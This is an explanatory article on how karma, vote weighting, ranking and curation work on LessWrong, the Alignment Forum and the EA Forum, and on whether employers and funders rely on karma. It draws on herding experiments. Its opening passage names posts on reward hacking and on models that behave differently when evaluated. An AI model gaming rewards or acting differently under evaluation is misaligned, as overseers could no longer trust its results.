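# Forum karma, upvotes and social media attention as informal rewards in alignment research

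## How do votes become karma, and karma become visibility?

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, including systems that may come to outperform the people in charge of them. Some of it is published in journals and at conferences, but much of it appears as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where software combines readers' votes into a score called karma. Researchers also announce their work on social media, where likes and reposts are another rough measure of attention. Karma and attention are informal rewards. They don't pay money, but a high score or a widely shared thread can bring a researcher readers, a reputation, and sometimes a grant or an approach from an employer. Which work gets rewarded depends partly on how these scores and counts are produced.

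"Awareness Jailbreaking: Revealing True Alignment in Evaluation-Aware Models" went up on LessWrong at 21:29 UTC on 29 December 2025 and takes about four minutes to read. Another alignment post, "Steering RL Training: Benchmarking Interventions Against Reward Hacking", followed at 21:55 and takes about nineteen. (Reward hacking is when a system in training finds a way to score well without doing the task.) In LessWrong's listing for that day, "Steering RL Training" has 72 points and 11 comments, while "Awareness Jailbreaking" has 11 points and no comments. The listing doesn't show how many people read each post, so points and comments are the main public evidence of how widely each one spread. The 72-point post may have been better, but the authors' names, the titles, or which voters were online that evening could also have made a difference. The two totals alone can't separate these explanations.

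### The three forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about rationality, meaning habits of thought that help people form true beliefs and reach their goals. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and AI has been a regular topic on the site from early on. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. According to the EA Forum's short history of the site, a full-time team relaunched LessWrong on new code in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. It runs on donations, which the team hopes will reduce any temptation to chase clicks.

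The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018, after a few months of open beta, and described it in the announcement as a single online hub for alignment researchers. It shares a database with LessWrong, and every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong too.

The EA Forum serves a neighbouring community, effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can, and many of whom work on AI risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the site, which for years used the same code as LessWrong with different settings. In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington (2026) announced in June 2026 that LessWrong had rebuilt its code in 2025 and that the Centre, with less than one full-time engineer on the forum, had begun moving it to a new codebase of its own. Evidence about votes on the EA Forum is therefore a good guide to LessWrong up to about 2025,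 and perhaps a weaker one after that.

### From votes to karma

A reader votes by clicking an up or down arrow beside a post or comment. Holding the arrow down, or double-tapping on a phone, casts a strong vote, which counts for more. The score beside the post is the net total. In the EA Forum manual's example, one upvote worth 1 point, three strong upvotes worth 2 each and one downvote worth 1 leave a post with 6 karma from 5 votes. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written, and on the EA Forum every co-author of a post receives its karma.

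A user's accumulated karma determines how many points their votes add or remove. LessWrong's current values come from a table that jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, wrote with others. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same values.

| Voter's karma (at least) | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
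| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Vote strength grows roughly with the logarithm of karma. Between 500 and 50,000 karma, each extra point of strong-vote strength takes two to two and a half times as much karma as the point before, so a user with 10,000 karma has a strong vote only one and a half times as strong as that of a user with 1,000. Normal votes have been capped at 2 points since February 2020. Almost all the inequality between voters therefore comes from the strong vote, and appears only when established users choose to cast one by holding down the button.

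Strong votes from high-karma users can have a large effect. Suppose five users with 10,000 karma each strong-upvote one post, and forty newcomers each upvote another. The first post gets 45 points and ranks above the second, which gets 40. Had the five voted normally, their post would have had 10 points. Their strong upvotes could also keep a post at +5 if forty newcomers downvoted it. The 72 points on "Steering RL Training" could come from eight strong upvotes by users with 10,000 karma or from single upvotes by 72 newcomers. Readers can see the number of votes by hovering over the score, but the page itself shows only the score. Since the LessWrong team introduced this extra weight, users have argued about whether established members deserve it.

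Karma also unlocks permissions. On LessWrong, users with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their own personal blog posts and ban people from commenting there. Users with more than 2,000 can also do this on their posts that moderators have put on the frontpage. On the EA Forum, authors need 100 karma to add co-authors without asking staff. LessWrong also automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. So researchers who write on these sites have some practical reasons to want karma, even if no employer looks at it.

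### From karma to the frontpage

Few readers go through everything, and the home page decides much of what they see. LessWrong's main list, Latest Posts, orders posts by karma and age together, so that a well-liked post stays near the top for longer and every post sinks in the end. The LessWrong FAQ, which the team published in 2019 and has since updated in places, describes the rule as the one that the technology news site Hacker News uses. The programmer amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, wrote out the simple form:

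score = (P − 1) / (T + 2)^G

Here P is the item's points, T is the hours since its submission, and G is a constant nicknamed "gravity". Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote, and adding 2 to the age keeps a brand-new item's score from approaching infinity. On LessWrong, P is karma, so stronger votes have a larger effect on a post's position on the page.

Hacker News's software set G to 1.8 by default in 2013. LessWrong can choose its own value, so this example illustrates the rule and may not match LessWrong's page. When G is 1.8, a post with 11 points two hours after publication scores the same as a post with 73 points after ten hours. T + 2 triples from 4 to 12, and 3 to the power 1.8 is about 7.2, so the older post needs about 7.2 times as many points after the subtraction. If G were 1, it would need only 31 points.

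The rule that Hacker News actually used in 2013 was somewhat harsher. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) describes a version in which the points term has an exponent of 0.8, so doubling the points raises the score by only about three quarters. Under that version, the ten-hour-old post would need about 119 points to draw level. Hacker News also multiplied the result by penalties, for example on controversial stories once they passed 40 comments.

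The choice of constants strongly affects how long a good post stays in view, and changing them would alter karma totals even if the quality of the writing stayed the same. For any G above zero, early points raise a post's visibility more than the same number of late points. The formula doesn't determine how much extra karma those early points attract, because that depends on how many people look further down the page.

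Before the formula applies, moderators review each new post and classify it as a Frontpage post or a Personal blogpost. Latest Posts displays only Frontpage posts unless a reader ticks a box. To qualify for Frontpage, a post must be relevant to the site's main interests, must not be about passing events, and must try to explain more than to persuade. An alignment post that reports a method or a result should usually qualify, but a post attacking a laboratory's decisions that week might well not, even if many people would have voted for it.

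According to announcements in LessWrong's *Site Meta*, the LessWrong team made a tab named "Enriched" the default home page for logged-in users in June 2024. The tab mixes recommendations, many of them for older posts, into the list of new ones. A post can therefore gain readers long after the formula has moved it down the list, which makes it even harder to infer readership from karma.

### Curation

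LessWrong's moderators can also promote posts directly. Each week they curate about three Frontpage posts they consider especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. Curated posts get a star beside the title, appear in their own section of the home page and are emailed to subscribers. In January 2025 the mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened the email. That is more than 15,000 people per curated post, though opening an email does not mean reading a long technical post.

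Votes are not among the criteria for curation, and moderators can choose a post with a modest score. Curation therefore adds a few people's judgment of what deserves attention to the crowd's. The readers it brings can also vote, so a high total on a curated post partly reflects the moderators' choice, and anyone comparing totals across posts would need to allow for that.

### The Alignment Forum's own count

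Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but membership is selective. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, it had between 50 and 100 members who could post without review. Members can also promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum, and the administrators give this curating role as the reason for the high bar. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. People usually become members by writing good alignment posts on LessWrong until several existing members want to see more of them.

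The criteria for Alignment Forum membership are loose. An administrator, replying in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, described looking through a candidate's comments and asking "would I reliably promote content like this?", but admitted that it was hard to say in detail what makes a comment helpful. Other people had got in because the administrator recognised their name from good alignment work, or because they attended an event that came with membership. In June 2021 Peter Hase published a post calling for more transparent membership standards. By August non-members could submit work through a queue, with a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. Submissions appear on LessWrong while they await a decision, and stay there whatever the outcome.

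Each post on the Alignment Forum has two scores, LessWrong karma and Alignment Forum karma. Votes by Alignment Forum members change both, while votes by other LessWrong users change only the LessWrong karma. LessWrong displays both scores, marking Alignment Forum karma with the symbol Ω, while the Alignment Forum displays only its own. Alignment Forum karma is the better candidate for a measure of research quality because it comes from a small group whom the administrators have picked for their knowledge of the subject. However, it is also noisier, because so few people can contribute to it, and it reflects the tastes of the administrators who pick them.

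### What the sites ask voters to judge

The LessWrong team encourages people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Votes should be based on the individual post or comment, not its author, and moderators may ban users who vote en masse or from duplicate accounts. The EA Forum's manual similarly describes an upvote on a comment as a sign that the reader appreciates it and thinks more people should see it. Both sites have a separate agreement vote for comments, which doesn't affect karma.

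Under this guidance, a vote need not reflect whether a claim is true. A reader can upvote an argument they believe is mistaken because it is interesting, and can pass over a careful replication because they don't want to see more like it. Voters also don't have to check anything or give a reason, as a journal's referees normally do.

The LessWrong team treats karma totals as evidence of quality. Its FAQ describes Latest Posts as balancing recency against quality, with karma as the indicator of quality. The Alignment Forum's FAQ goes further and lists the distributed rating of quality, with "peer review" in quotation marks beside it, among the reasons to prefer a forum to a journal. Karma's designers hoped it would help assess research, so it would be too simple to call it a popularity count that outsiders have mistaken for an assessment.

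That hope is reasonable if readers mostly want to see more good research, and it seems more reasonable for specialists than for a general readership. There is a little evidence of what the specialists wanted. During the Alignment Forum's beta, the team asked 34 early users how often they would like to see different kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4, new machine-learning work 4.2, clearer explanations and summaries of earlier research 3.7, and forecasting about advanced AI 2.2. If members vote for what they want more of, Alignment Forum karma should favour new research over summaries. But the survey covered only 34 beta users, so it is weak evidence of how members vote today, and people don't always click on what they say they want to read. In LessWrong's Annual Review, users reassess posts at least a year old, which gives a later judgement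 to compare with the first votes.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. A score may track quality fairly well while nobody acts on it, but once people select by the score or work towards it, they also favour whatever else raises it.

*Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* describes a system built to recommend the posts that LessWrong readers were most likely to click. It kept putting the most clickbait-like posts at the top. "The algorithm is good at the stated objective but not my actual objective", its developer wrote. As a crude fix, half of all recommendations now had to be more than a year old, 30% between 30 days and a year old, and 20% newer, and the system also rotated its suggestions more. The age limits lowered the share of recommendations that people clicked, but the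 developer thought this was obviously worth it.

That went wrong without any author changing anything, because the algorithm only surfaced clickbait that was already in the archive. Karma might fail in a similar way, by misleading the people who read the scores. A grantmaker who sees scores of 72 and 11 and concludes that the first piece of research is better may be wrong, even if everyone wrote and voted in good faith. Researchers could check for this by comparing karma with some other judgement of the same posts.

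Scores can also change what authors write. Someone whose careful post gets 11 points may choose a broader topic or a more striking title next time, or may stop posting. Since most people like to have readers, this could change which research exists even if every employer and funder ignored karma. Comparing scores with expert opinion on existing posts would not reveal this effect. Detecting it requires evidence about what authors did after they saw their scores, which is harder to collect.

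## Do employers and funders use karma to judge researchers?

An employer or funder could judge research by the score itself, preferring a 72-point post to an 11-point one. They could also ignore the score and read the posts as samples of the author's work, or simply favour a name they have seen on the frontpage for years. Researchers have a direct reason to chase points if selectors go by the score. If selectors read the posts instead, karma helps an author only by bringing the posts to their attention, and a popular but careless post could count against its author.

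There is fairly good evidence that public posts lead to job approaches and that being known to the right people helps with grants. No AI safety employer or funder appears to have said publicly that it consulted a karma total, and one research organisation has said that it ignores forum records. Much of this evidence comes from people's accounts of their own experience, so it shows that these things happen but not how often.

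### Posts that brought job approaches

Marius Hobbhahn applied for several full-time AI safety jobs in 2022 and then ran hiring rounds at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In 2023 he wrote that several people and organisations had contacted him to suggest he apply for a job or to ask for help with a project, and that they had almost always mentioned one of his public blog posts as the reason. He concluded that they had thought of him because there was public evidence of his abilities.

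His advice to applicants, though, is about projects rather than popularity. He imagines two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside. Both have a decent background in machine learning and good ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. The employer can judge that candidate's skills directly, and can also see that they finish what they start and probably enjoy the work. Hobbhahn thinks this small difference in experience matters hugely to the employer. A karma total would give the employer almost none of this information. He also warns applicants against joining lots of projects just to be visible without contributing much, because colleagues will soon notice if they lack the skills.

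An author of literature reviews has described a similar experience on LessWrong. The author's inconclusive reviews usually get between 40 and 70 karma. The exceptions were two posts that made a big claim and later retracted it, both of which scored very well. Yet people often ask this author to do literature reviews, and the author assumes that the dull posts nobody comments on contribute to the reputation that attracts them. That is a guess, and the two high-scoring posts may have brought in some of the work. But a modest score could plausibly be enough, because although a post needs many approving readers to get 500 points, a commission needs only one reader who wants a review done and can tell that this one is good.

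Both accounts come from people for whom public writing worked. Someone who wrote several good posts and never heard from an employer has less reason to write about it, so these cases don't show how likely a new researcher is to get the same result. They do suggest that the employers and clients who got in touch had read some of the writing or heard about it from someone who had.

### How much an application reveals

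Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the claim in Hobbhahn's post that a rejection without an interview tells applicants they clearly aren't ready yet. Nanda replied that he had screened a lot of CVs and found the process very noisy, because it was easy to favour credentials and other signals that are quick to read. He also mentors fellows at MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, where his application included a ten-hour work task. He said the difference between what he learned from the task and from a CV was "like night and day". He accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper and rejected others who looked strong.

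The two agree on more than this exchange suggests, since both want to see work that resembles the job. Hobbhahn, who had done perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year, also thinks a well-designed interview quickly reveals the limits of someone's expertise. They disagree about the first sift, before any interview or task, which is probably where a forum reputation can matter most. An employer reading a hundred CVs in an afternoon may well remember a candidate's post, and if the sift is as noisy as Nanda says, this small advantage could decide who gets an interview.

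A long enough work task should reduce that advantage. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants for his 2025 round to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem. He said he wanted the most promising people, not just those with the best credentials. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, a listing of the same call, adds that about 32 people would go on to a paid five-week online phase, and about eight of those to twelve weeks of research in Berkeley. When choosing the eight, Nanda would have had five weeks of their research to judge, and could have learned very little more from their karma scores.

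The clearest statement about forum records comes from a staff member at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism. In a 2023 EA Forum thread, *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, users discussed why so many people post anonymously, and some feared they would lose jobs over their opinions. The staff member replied that "we don't take people's EA Forum user history into account at all when hiring", and noted that several of the users with the highest total karma worked at the organisation.

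Another reader found this hard to believe. Suppose someone has written the best post in existence on whether mealworms suffer, and applies to do research on invertebrate sentience. Would Rethink Priorities really not look at the post? The answers made the original statement a good deal narrower:

- The organisation relied mainly on test tasks. It had also graded writing samples in the past, and an applicant could submit a forum post as one.
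- According to a colleague, who was not speaking for the organisation, a very good post could help persuade staff to invite its author to apply. The invitation gave no advantage after that.
- The colleague thought that checking forum histories would favour active users without reliably identifying the best candidate.
- The first speaker's main point had been that downvoted comments and controversial opinions did not affect employment.

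Rethink Priorities' staff said the organization used posts in two ways but ignored their karma. The staff member observed that people who write very good posts usually do well on the test tasks anyway, which could explain why so many high-karma users worked there. Some of them may also have earned much of their karma after they were hired, because researchers often publish their employer's work on the forum. High-karma researchers would therefore probably have good jobs even if no employer looked at karma.

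### What a fellowship found when it checked

MATS, one of the main routes into AI safety research, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to its *10.0 process & design questions*, MATS received 2,203 unique applications for summer 2026. Mentors' research groups, known as streams, ranked 189 of these applicants, and 126 got offers.

MATS has also published its scoring formula. Language models graded the materials of those who passed the first stage, and on the track for empirical research they combined the grades like this:

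score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

They multiplied the research-skills grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. About 600 people with the highest scores went through to the mentors. The formula doesn't include karma, but a forum post could still affect the research-skills grade if an applicant described it, and mentors might have recognised some names when they ranked the applicants.

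MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) tested something a little like karma. Applicants ticked boxes for the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes, and the analysis used the number of boxes to predict whether any stream ranked them. The count had an AUC of 0.525. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one, so guessing would give 0.5. A question that asked applicants to order AI risks, scored against a reference ordering, did better at 0.646.

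MATS suggests that the count failed because a form that records only the number of programmes makes one serious programme look much the same as several superficial ones. It recommends asking instead what applicants have built, published or contributed. Karma totals have a similar defect, since a long investigation and a few dozen agreeable comments can produce the same number. But the boxes didn't measure forum activity, so this comparison is only suggestive.

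The results for references are firmer. Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation had a 12.4% higher chance of being ranked (apparently percentage points), the strongest effect of any type of reference. References from government, policy and other industries tended to go with lower chances. This is good evidence that being known inside the field is associated with selection, but the effect need not be favouritism, since a referee may know things about an applicant's work that the application doesn't show.

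MATS then compared selection with what happened afterwards, which few employers or funders have done in public. MATS (2026) found that scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted who got in, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. But in three cohorts the scores had practically no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may be partly because only admitted applicants were rated, and most of them had probably done well on the test, which makes any relationship harder to see. Even so, for several cohorts selectors relied on an easily compared score that was of little use for predicting how admitted people would perform. This is a reason to worry about sorting applicants by karma.

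Applications in general didn't predict performance very well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), all the application measures together explained about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. MATS summarises this as at most about 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. The cohorts had 55 to 67 fellows each, so the differences between them may not mean much. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three.

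Earlier publications were more useful for predicting later ones. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) found that a reviewer's score for an applicant's publication record contributed more than any other feature in the two cohorts that had such scores. The samples were again small, and MATS tested the predictions on the same people it had used to make them, so they will look more accurate than they are. The records of former fellows also count papers and citations, so a fellow whose best work appeared only on the Alignment Forum would presumably look unproductive.

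MATS still doesn't mention karma in its application procedure. For the round that closed in September 2026, it asked for applicants' backgrounds, short written answers and the contact details of two referees to contact later. Applicants for empirical research who passed this stage took one or two tests of research taste and technical skill before applying to particular streams.

One former fellow who took part in MATS twice, most recently in summer 2025, argued that selection put too much weight on academic record and coding, and too little on understanding why AI might be dangerous. The fellow suggested "something like LessWrong karma but harder to Goodhart" as a better metric. This implies that karma tracks whether a person has thought hard about the problem, which the tests miss. It also suggests that MATS was not already using karma.

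### Who gets grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes many grants for AI safety research. After its August 2019 round, a commenter on the EA Forum noticed that most of the people it had funded to do independent safety research had little or no online presence. The commenter could think of only two exceptions, Alex Turner and David Manheim. The commenter would instead have been most excited to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, such as John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes and Evan Hubinger.

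One of the fund's managers replied that they, too, were most excited about people who discussed alignment online, but that few such people had applied. Some of the grantees had found the fund through another manager's networking. The first manager also said there might be some disagreement about which online contributions are a sign of competence.

A second reply gave a simpler explanation, that most alignment researchers post little or nothing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The commenter thought that people met at private research retreats were better, on average, than people posting online. They also doubted that the managers were prejudiced against forum users, because Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and helped run the fund, would if anything favor them.

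One of the writers on the commenter's list also joined the discussion. They had applied once, without much effort and before they had any public posts, and the fund had turned them down. They were about to apply seriously but had no references because they didn't know many researchers. They guessed that people who write online are slightly more isolated than average, since someone with expert colleagues can get feedback over lunch, but they didn't think the effect was large.

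This exchange is the best evidence that a grantmaker valued forum activity. The manager liked people who joined the discussion but did not mention their karma. The exchange also shows that a preference can have little effect when the people it favors don't apply. In 2019, good posts did little for a researcher without contacts who never applied.

The fund's explanations of its April 2019 grants show what persuaded its managers. One manager recommended three independent researchers partly because every conversation with them had taught the manager a lot about AI safety. The manager had also previously founded a company with one of them. Another manager backed Alex Turner but doubted that his line of research would make much progress on the central problems, and would not have recommended so large a grant, or perhaps any, without endorsements from other researchers. In another case, the manager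 had read only a little of the applicant's research and found it promising, but said that this was not the reason for the grant.

Grantmakers rely on people they know partly because they have little time. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million in 2022, according to Linch (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, and a comment there put its staff at around one and a half full-time equivalents. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, that leaves about 11 hours per grant, which must also cover rejected applications and running the fund. With so little time, a funder can't read an unfamiliar research agenda closely and might reasonably ask someone who already has.

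FAR.AI, a research organisation that also makes grants, says on its page *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because its capacity to evaluate proposals is limited. It plans to open public calls later. Under the current rule, karma can't directly earn a researcher a grant, but a widely read post can bring them to the attention of an expert who might nominate them.

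### What funders say they look for

The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose team previously made grants through the Long-Term Future Fund, lists its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. It looks for a clear account of how the work would reduce AI risk and favours people with a record of valuable work, especially in a related area. Newcomers can qualify by showing other signs of promise. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, others add their own scores, and the fund approves applications whose average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. The scorers have at least read the application and an assessment of it, whereas forum users can vote on a post without reading it.

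ARM Fund does mention audience size once. It counts its early support for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, among its better grants, and notes that his work has reached hundreds of thousands of new people. Audience size is a reasonable measure for a project meant to reach people, but it wouldn't be for a grant to prove a theorem.

Other recent criteria also concern work and judgment. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round in 2026 that offered $5,000 to $50,000 for each successful project and would pay for exploratory work "justified by prior accomplishments". Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, takes on MATS fellows to work with its technical AI safety team. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* says the funder wants clear communication, critical thinking, good judgment and ownership of one's work. Someone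 who reads a candidate's forum posts could find evidence of most of these qualities.

Public reputation has a more explicit role in deciding who gives money away. Manifund's regranting scheme gives individuals a budget to distribute as they see fit. *Who we'd like as regrantors* named people Manifund hoped to recruit, including a group of "take-havers" with good and unusual opinions about AI, among them Habryka and the independent researcher Richard Ngo. Manifund can only know that someone has good opinions if they have expressed them somewhere, so public writing may influence grants indirectly, by helping to determine who makes them.

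Researchers can also lose support because of their known opinions. In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, one user reported that an influential figure in effective altruism had refused to support their project because of their opinions. Another had heard of a candidate who lost an opportunity because their public writing suggested the wrong views about the importance of the future, though the candidate was the only source for this. Others in the thread thought such cases were rare, and one said they had benefited overall from criticising a long list of organisations. In the two reported cases, the harm came from the writer's perceived views, and neither involved a low karma score.

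Published criteria can't show whether karma influences individual selectors, because hardly anyone would write down that they had looked at it. A grantmaker who follows a link from an application to a LessWrong post will see the score beside the title before reading the post. Nobody seems to have tested whether that changes the grantmaker's opinion of it. MATS already knows whom it admitted and how mentors rated them. If it also asked applicants for their LessWrong usernames, it could easily check whether karma predicts admission, and whether it predicts good research any better than the coding test did.

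## Do early votes snowball?

If employers and grantmakers notice researchers partly through popular posts, it matters how posts become popular. The first few votes could raise a post's final score in two ways. One is herding, where readers rate a post higher because others already have. They may upvote a post at 20 points that they would have passed over at 2. The other is a visibility effect, where more people see high-scoring posts because the software puts them nearer the top of the page. This can raise a post's score even if every reader judges it independently. Hiding scores from readers would stop the herding but not the visibility effect.

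Ordinary vote records can't show whether either effect exists. Posts with high early scores usually end up with high final scores, but they may just be better posts. Researchers have to assign early votes at random to separate luck from quality.

### Copying the score

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether early votes snowball on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. They could not name the site for legal reasons, but Aral said it worked along the lines of Reddit. Over five months, they manipulated the first rating of randomly chosen comments in a sample of 101,281. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an artificial upvote, 1,942 got an artificial downvote, and the other 95,290 served as controls.

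The first person to view an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of a control comment. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally upvote a comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after the artificial upvote. Viewers were no more likely to downvote these comments, so extra downvotes didn't offset the gain, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. MIT News reports that the upvoted comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

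Artificial downvotes left final ratings about the same as the controls'. Some readers followed with downvotes of their own, but more responded by upvoting. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who did not take part, suggested that the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally inclined to be positive.

The site didn't sort these comments by popularity, so an extra point didn't make a comment easier to find, and the effect came from how people reacted to the number. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explains that the researchers also checked whether the artificial votes had merely attracted more generous voters, and found little sign of this. The votes drew in more voters, but the same groups of users also gave a larger share of upvotes than before, so at least some people's opinions had changed.

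A LessWrong post, *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, concluded that the bias should be worse on LessWrong, which, unlike the news site, sorts by popularity. This is plausible, but it assumes that LessWrong's readers copy each other as much as the news site's readers did. On the news site, the copying varied a lot by subject. Muchnik and colleagues found it for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but did not detect it for economics, IT, general news or "fun". A post about how a neural network represents numbers seems closer to IT, while a post attacking a laboratory's safety policy seems closer to politics. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference depended on how subjective or emotional a topic is. If subjectivity explains it, a conceptual alignment argument that nobody can check by running code may be more open to herding than an experiment.

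It also mattered whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Many users of the alignment forums know one another, and authors' names appear beside their posts, so friendships could well affect votes there.

### When votes also move the post

On Reddit, votes affect a post's position as well as its score. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a program there between September 2013 and January 2014 that picked the newest post every two minutes. The program randomly gave the post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Of 93,019 posts, 30,998 got an upvote, 30,796 got a downvote and 31,225 got no vote.

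A single random upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a single random downvote lowered it by 5%. Collins, in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, puts the average score of the upvoted posts at a bit over 32, so one random upvote led to about three extra points from other people. But very few posts scored near the average. At least half ended with a score of 2 or less whether they were upvoted, downvoted or left alone, and the upvote mattered mostly for posts that were already going to do well. An upvoted post was 8% more likely than a control to reach 1,000 points and 25% more likely to reach 2,000, though the 25% figure is less reliable than the average effect because few posts got that far. Downvoted posts were about as likely as controls to reach the top.

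Glenski and Weninger are confident that most of the gain came from visibility. Reddit ranks posts by score, and most votes there are upvotes, so a post that more people see will usually gain points. Their explanation is an inference, because the experiment had no condition that changed a post's score but kept its position the same. For posts, it made little difference whether the vote came immediately or an hour later, though they had expected the earliest votes to have the largest effect.

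A parallel experiment on 96,486 Reddit comments found nearly the opposite of what happened on the news site. An upvote didn't significantly raise a comment's average score, while a downvote cut it by 37%. This is probably because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default. In a long thread, one downvote can hide a comment from most readers, who then can't give it the sympathetic upvotes that made up for early downvotes on the news site. Small differences in how sites display comments seem to determine which early votes have a lasting effect, so it's risky to apply either site's percentages to LessWrong.

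The effects also varied across Reddit's communities. Among the 500 with the most posts, 22% showed a significant effect from upvotes and about the same share from downvotes, but only 5% showed both.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Neither field experiment shows how far luck can carry a bad post or hold back a good one, because each post went through voting only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by tracking the same songs through several separate runs. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, listened to songs, rated them and downloaded any they liked.

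Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website divided the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. If success depended only on the songs and the listeners' tastes, the eight worlds should have produced much the same hits.

Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in each world than among the people who chose independently, and different songs became popular in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its market share among the independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible.

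The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions, so download counts could influence people but not a song's position. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, as on a frontpage. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the second experiment. Ranking therefore seems to add to the effect of visible numbers, although the change of layout may also have contributed.

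In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true popularity of the songs and showed the false figures to some of their 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole didn't stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered.

If forum posts behave like the songs in the Music Lab experiment, very good posts will rarely sink and very poor ones will rarely top the page, but scores in between will be a poor guide to which posts readers would have preferred if they had chosen independently. Even the independent listeners' choices measured only taste. An alignment post, unlike a song, can contain a mistake even if everyone who reads it likes it, so Music Lab probably makes popularity look like a better guide to quality than it would be for research.

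### What one strong vote buys

The frontpage formula can be used to estimate how much longer an upvote keeps a forum post on the first page. One example is a post with 5 points that would drop off ten hours after publication, but then gets a strong upvote worth 9 from a user with between 10,000 and 25,000 karma, taking it to 14 points.

The simple version of the formula ranks a post with P points after T hours by (P − 1) / (T + 2)^G, where G is the gravity constant. Without the strong vote, the post leaves the page when this falls to 4 / 12^G. With it, the post leaves when 13 / (T + 2)^G reaches the same value, so:

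T + 2 = 12 × (13 / 4)^(1/G)

If G is 1.8, the Hacker News default, the right-hand side is about 23.1 and T is about 21. One vote keeps the post on the page 11 hours longer, slightly more than doubling its time there. In general, the vote adds about 0.92 × (T + 2) hours, where T here is the age at which the post would otherwise have left, so a post that would have lasted a day gains about another day.

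The gain depends on LessWrong's settings. Under the harsher rule in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, it is about 8 hours. If G were 1, it would be 27. The post's existing score matters even more. The same nine-point vote on a post with 50 points gains it a little over one hour, because the vote raises the points term by less than a fifth instead of more than tripling it. A strong vote therefore affects visibility most on new posts and posts with few votes, where the crowd's opinion is least settled.

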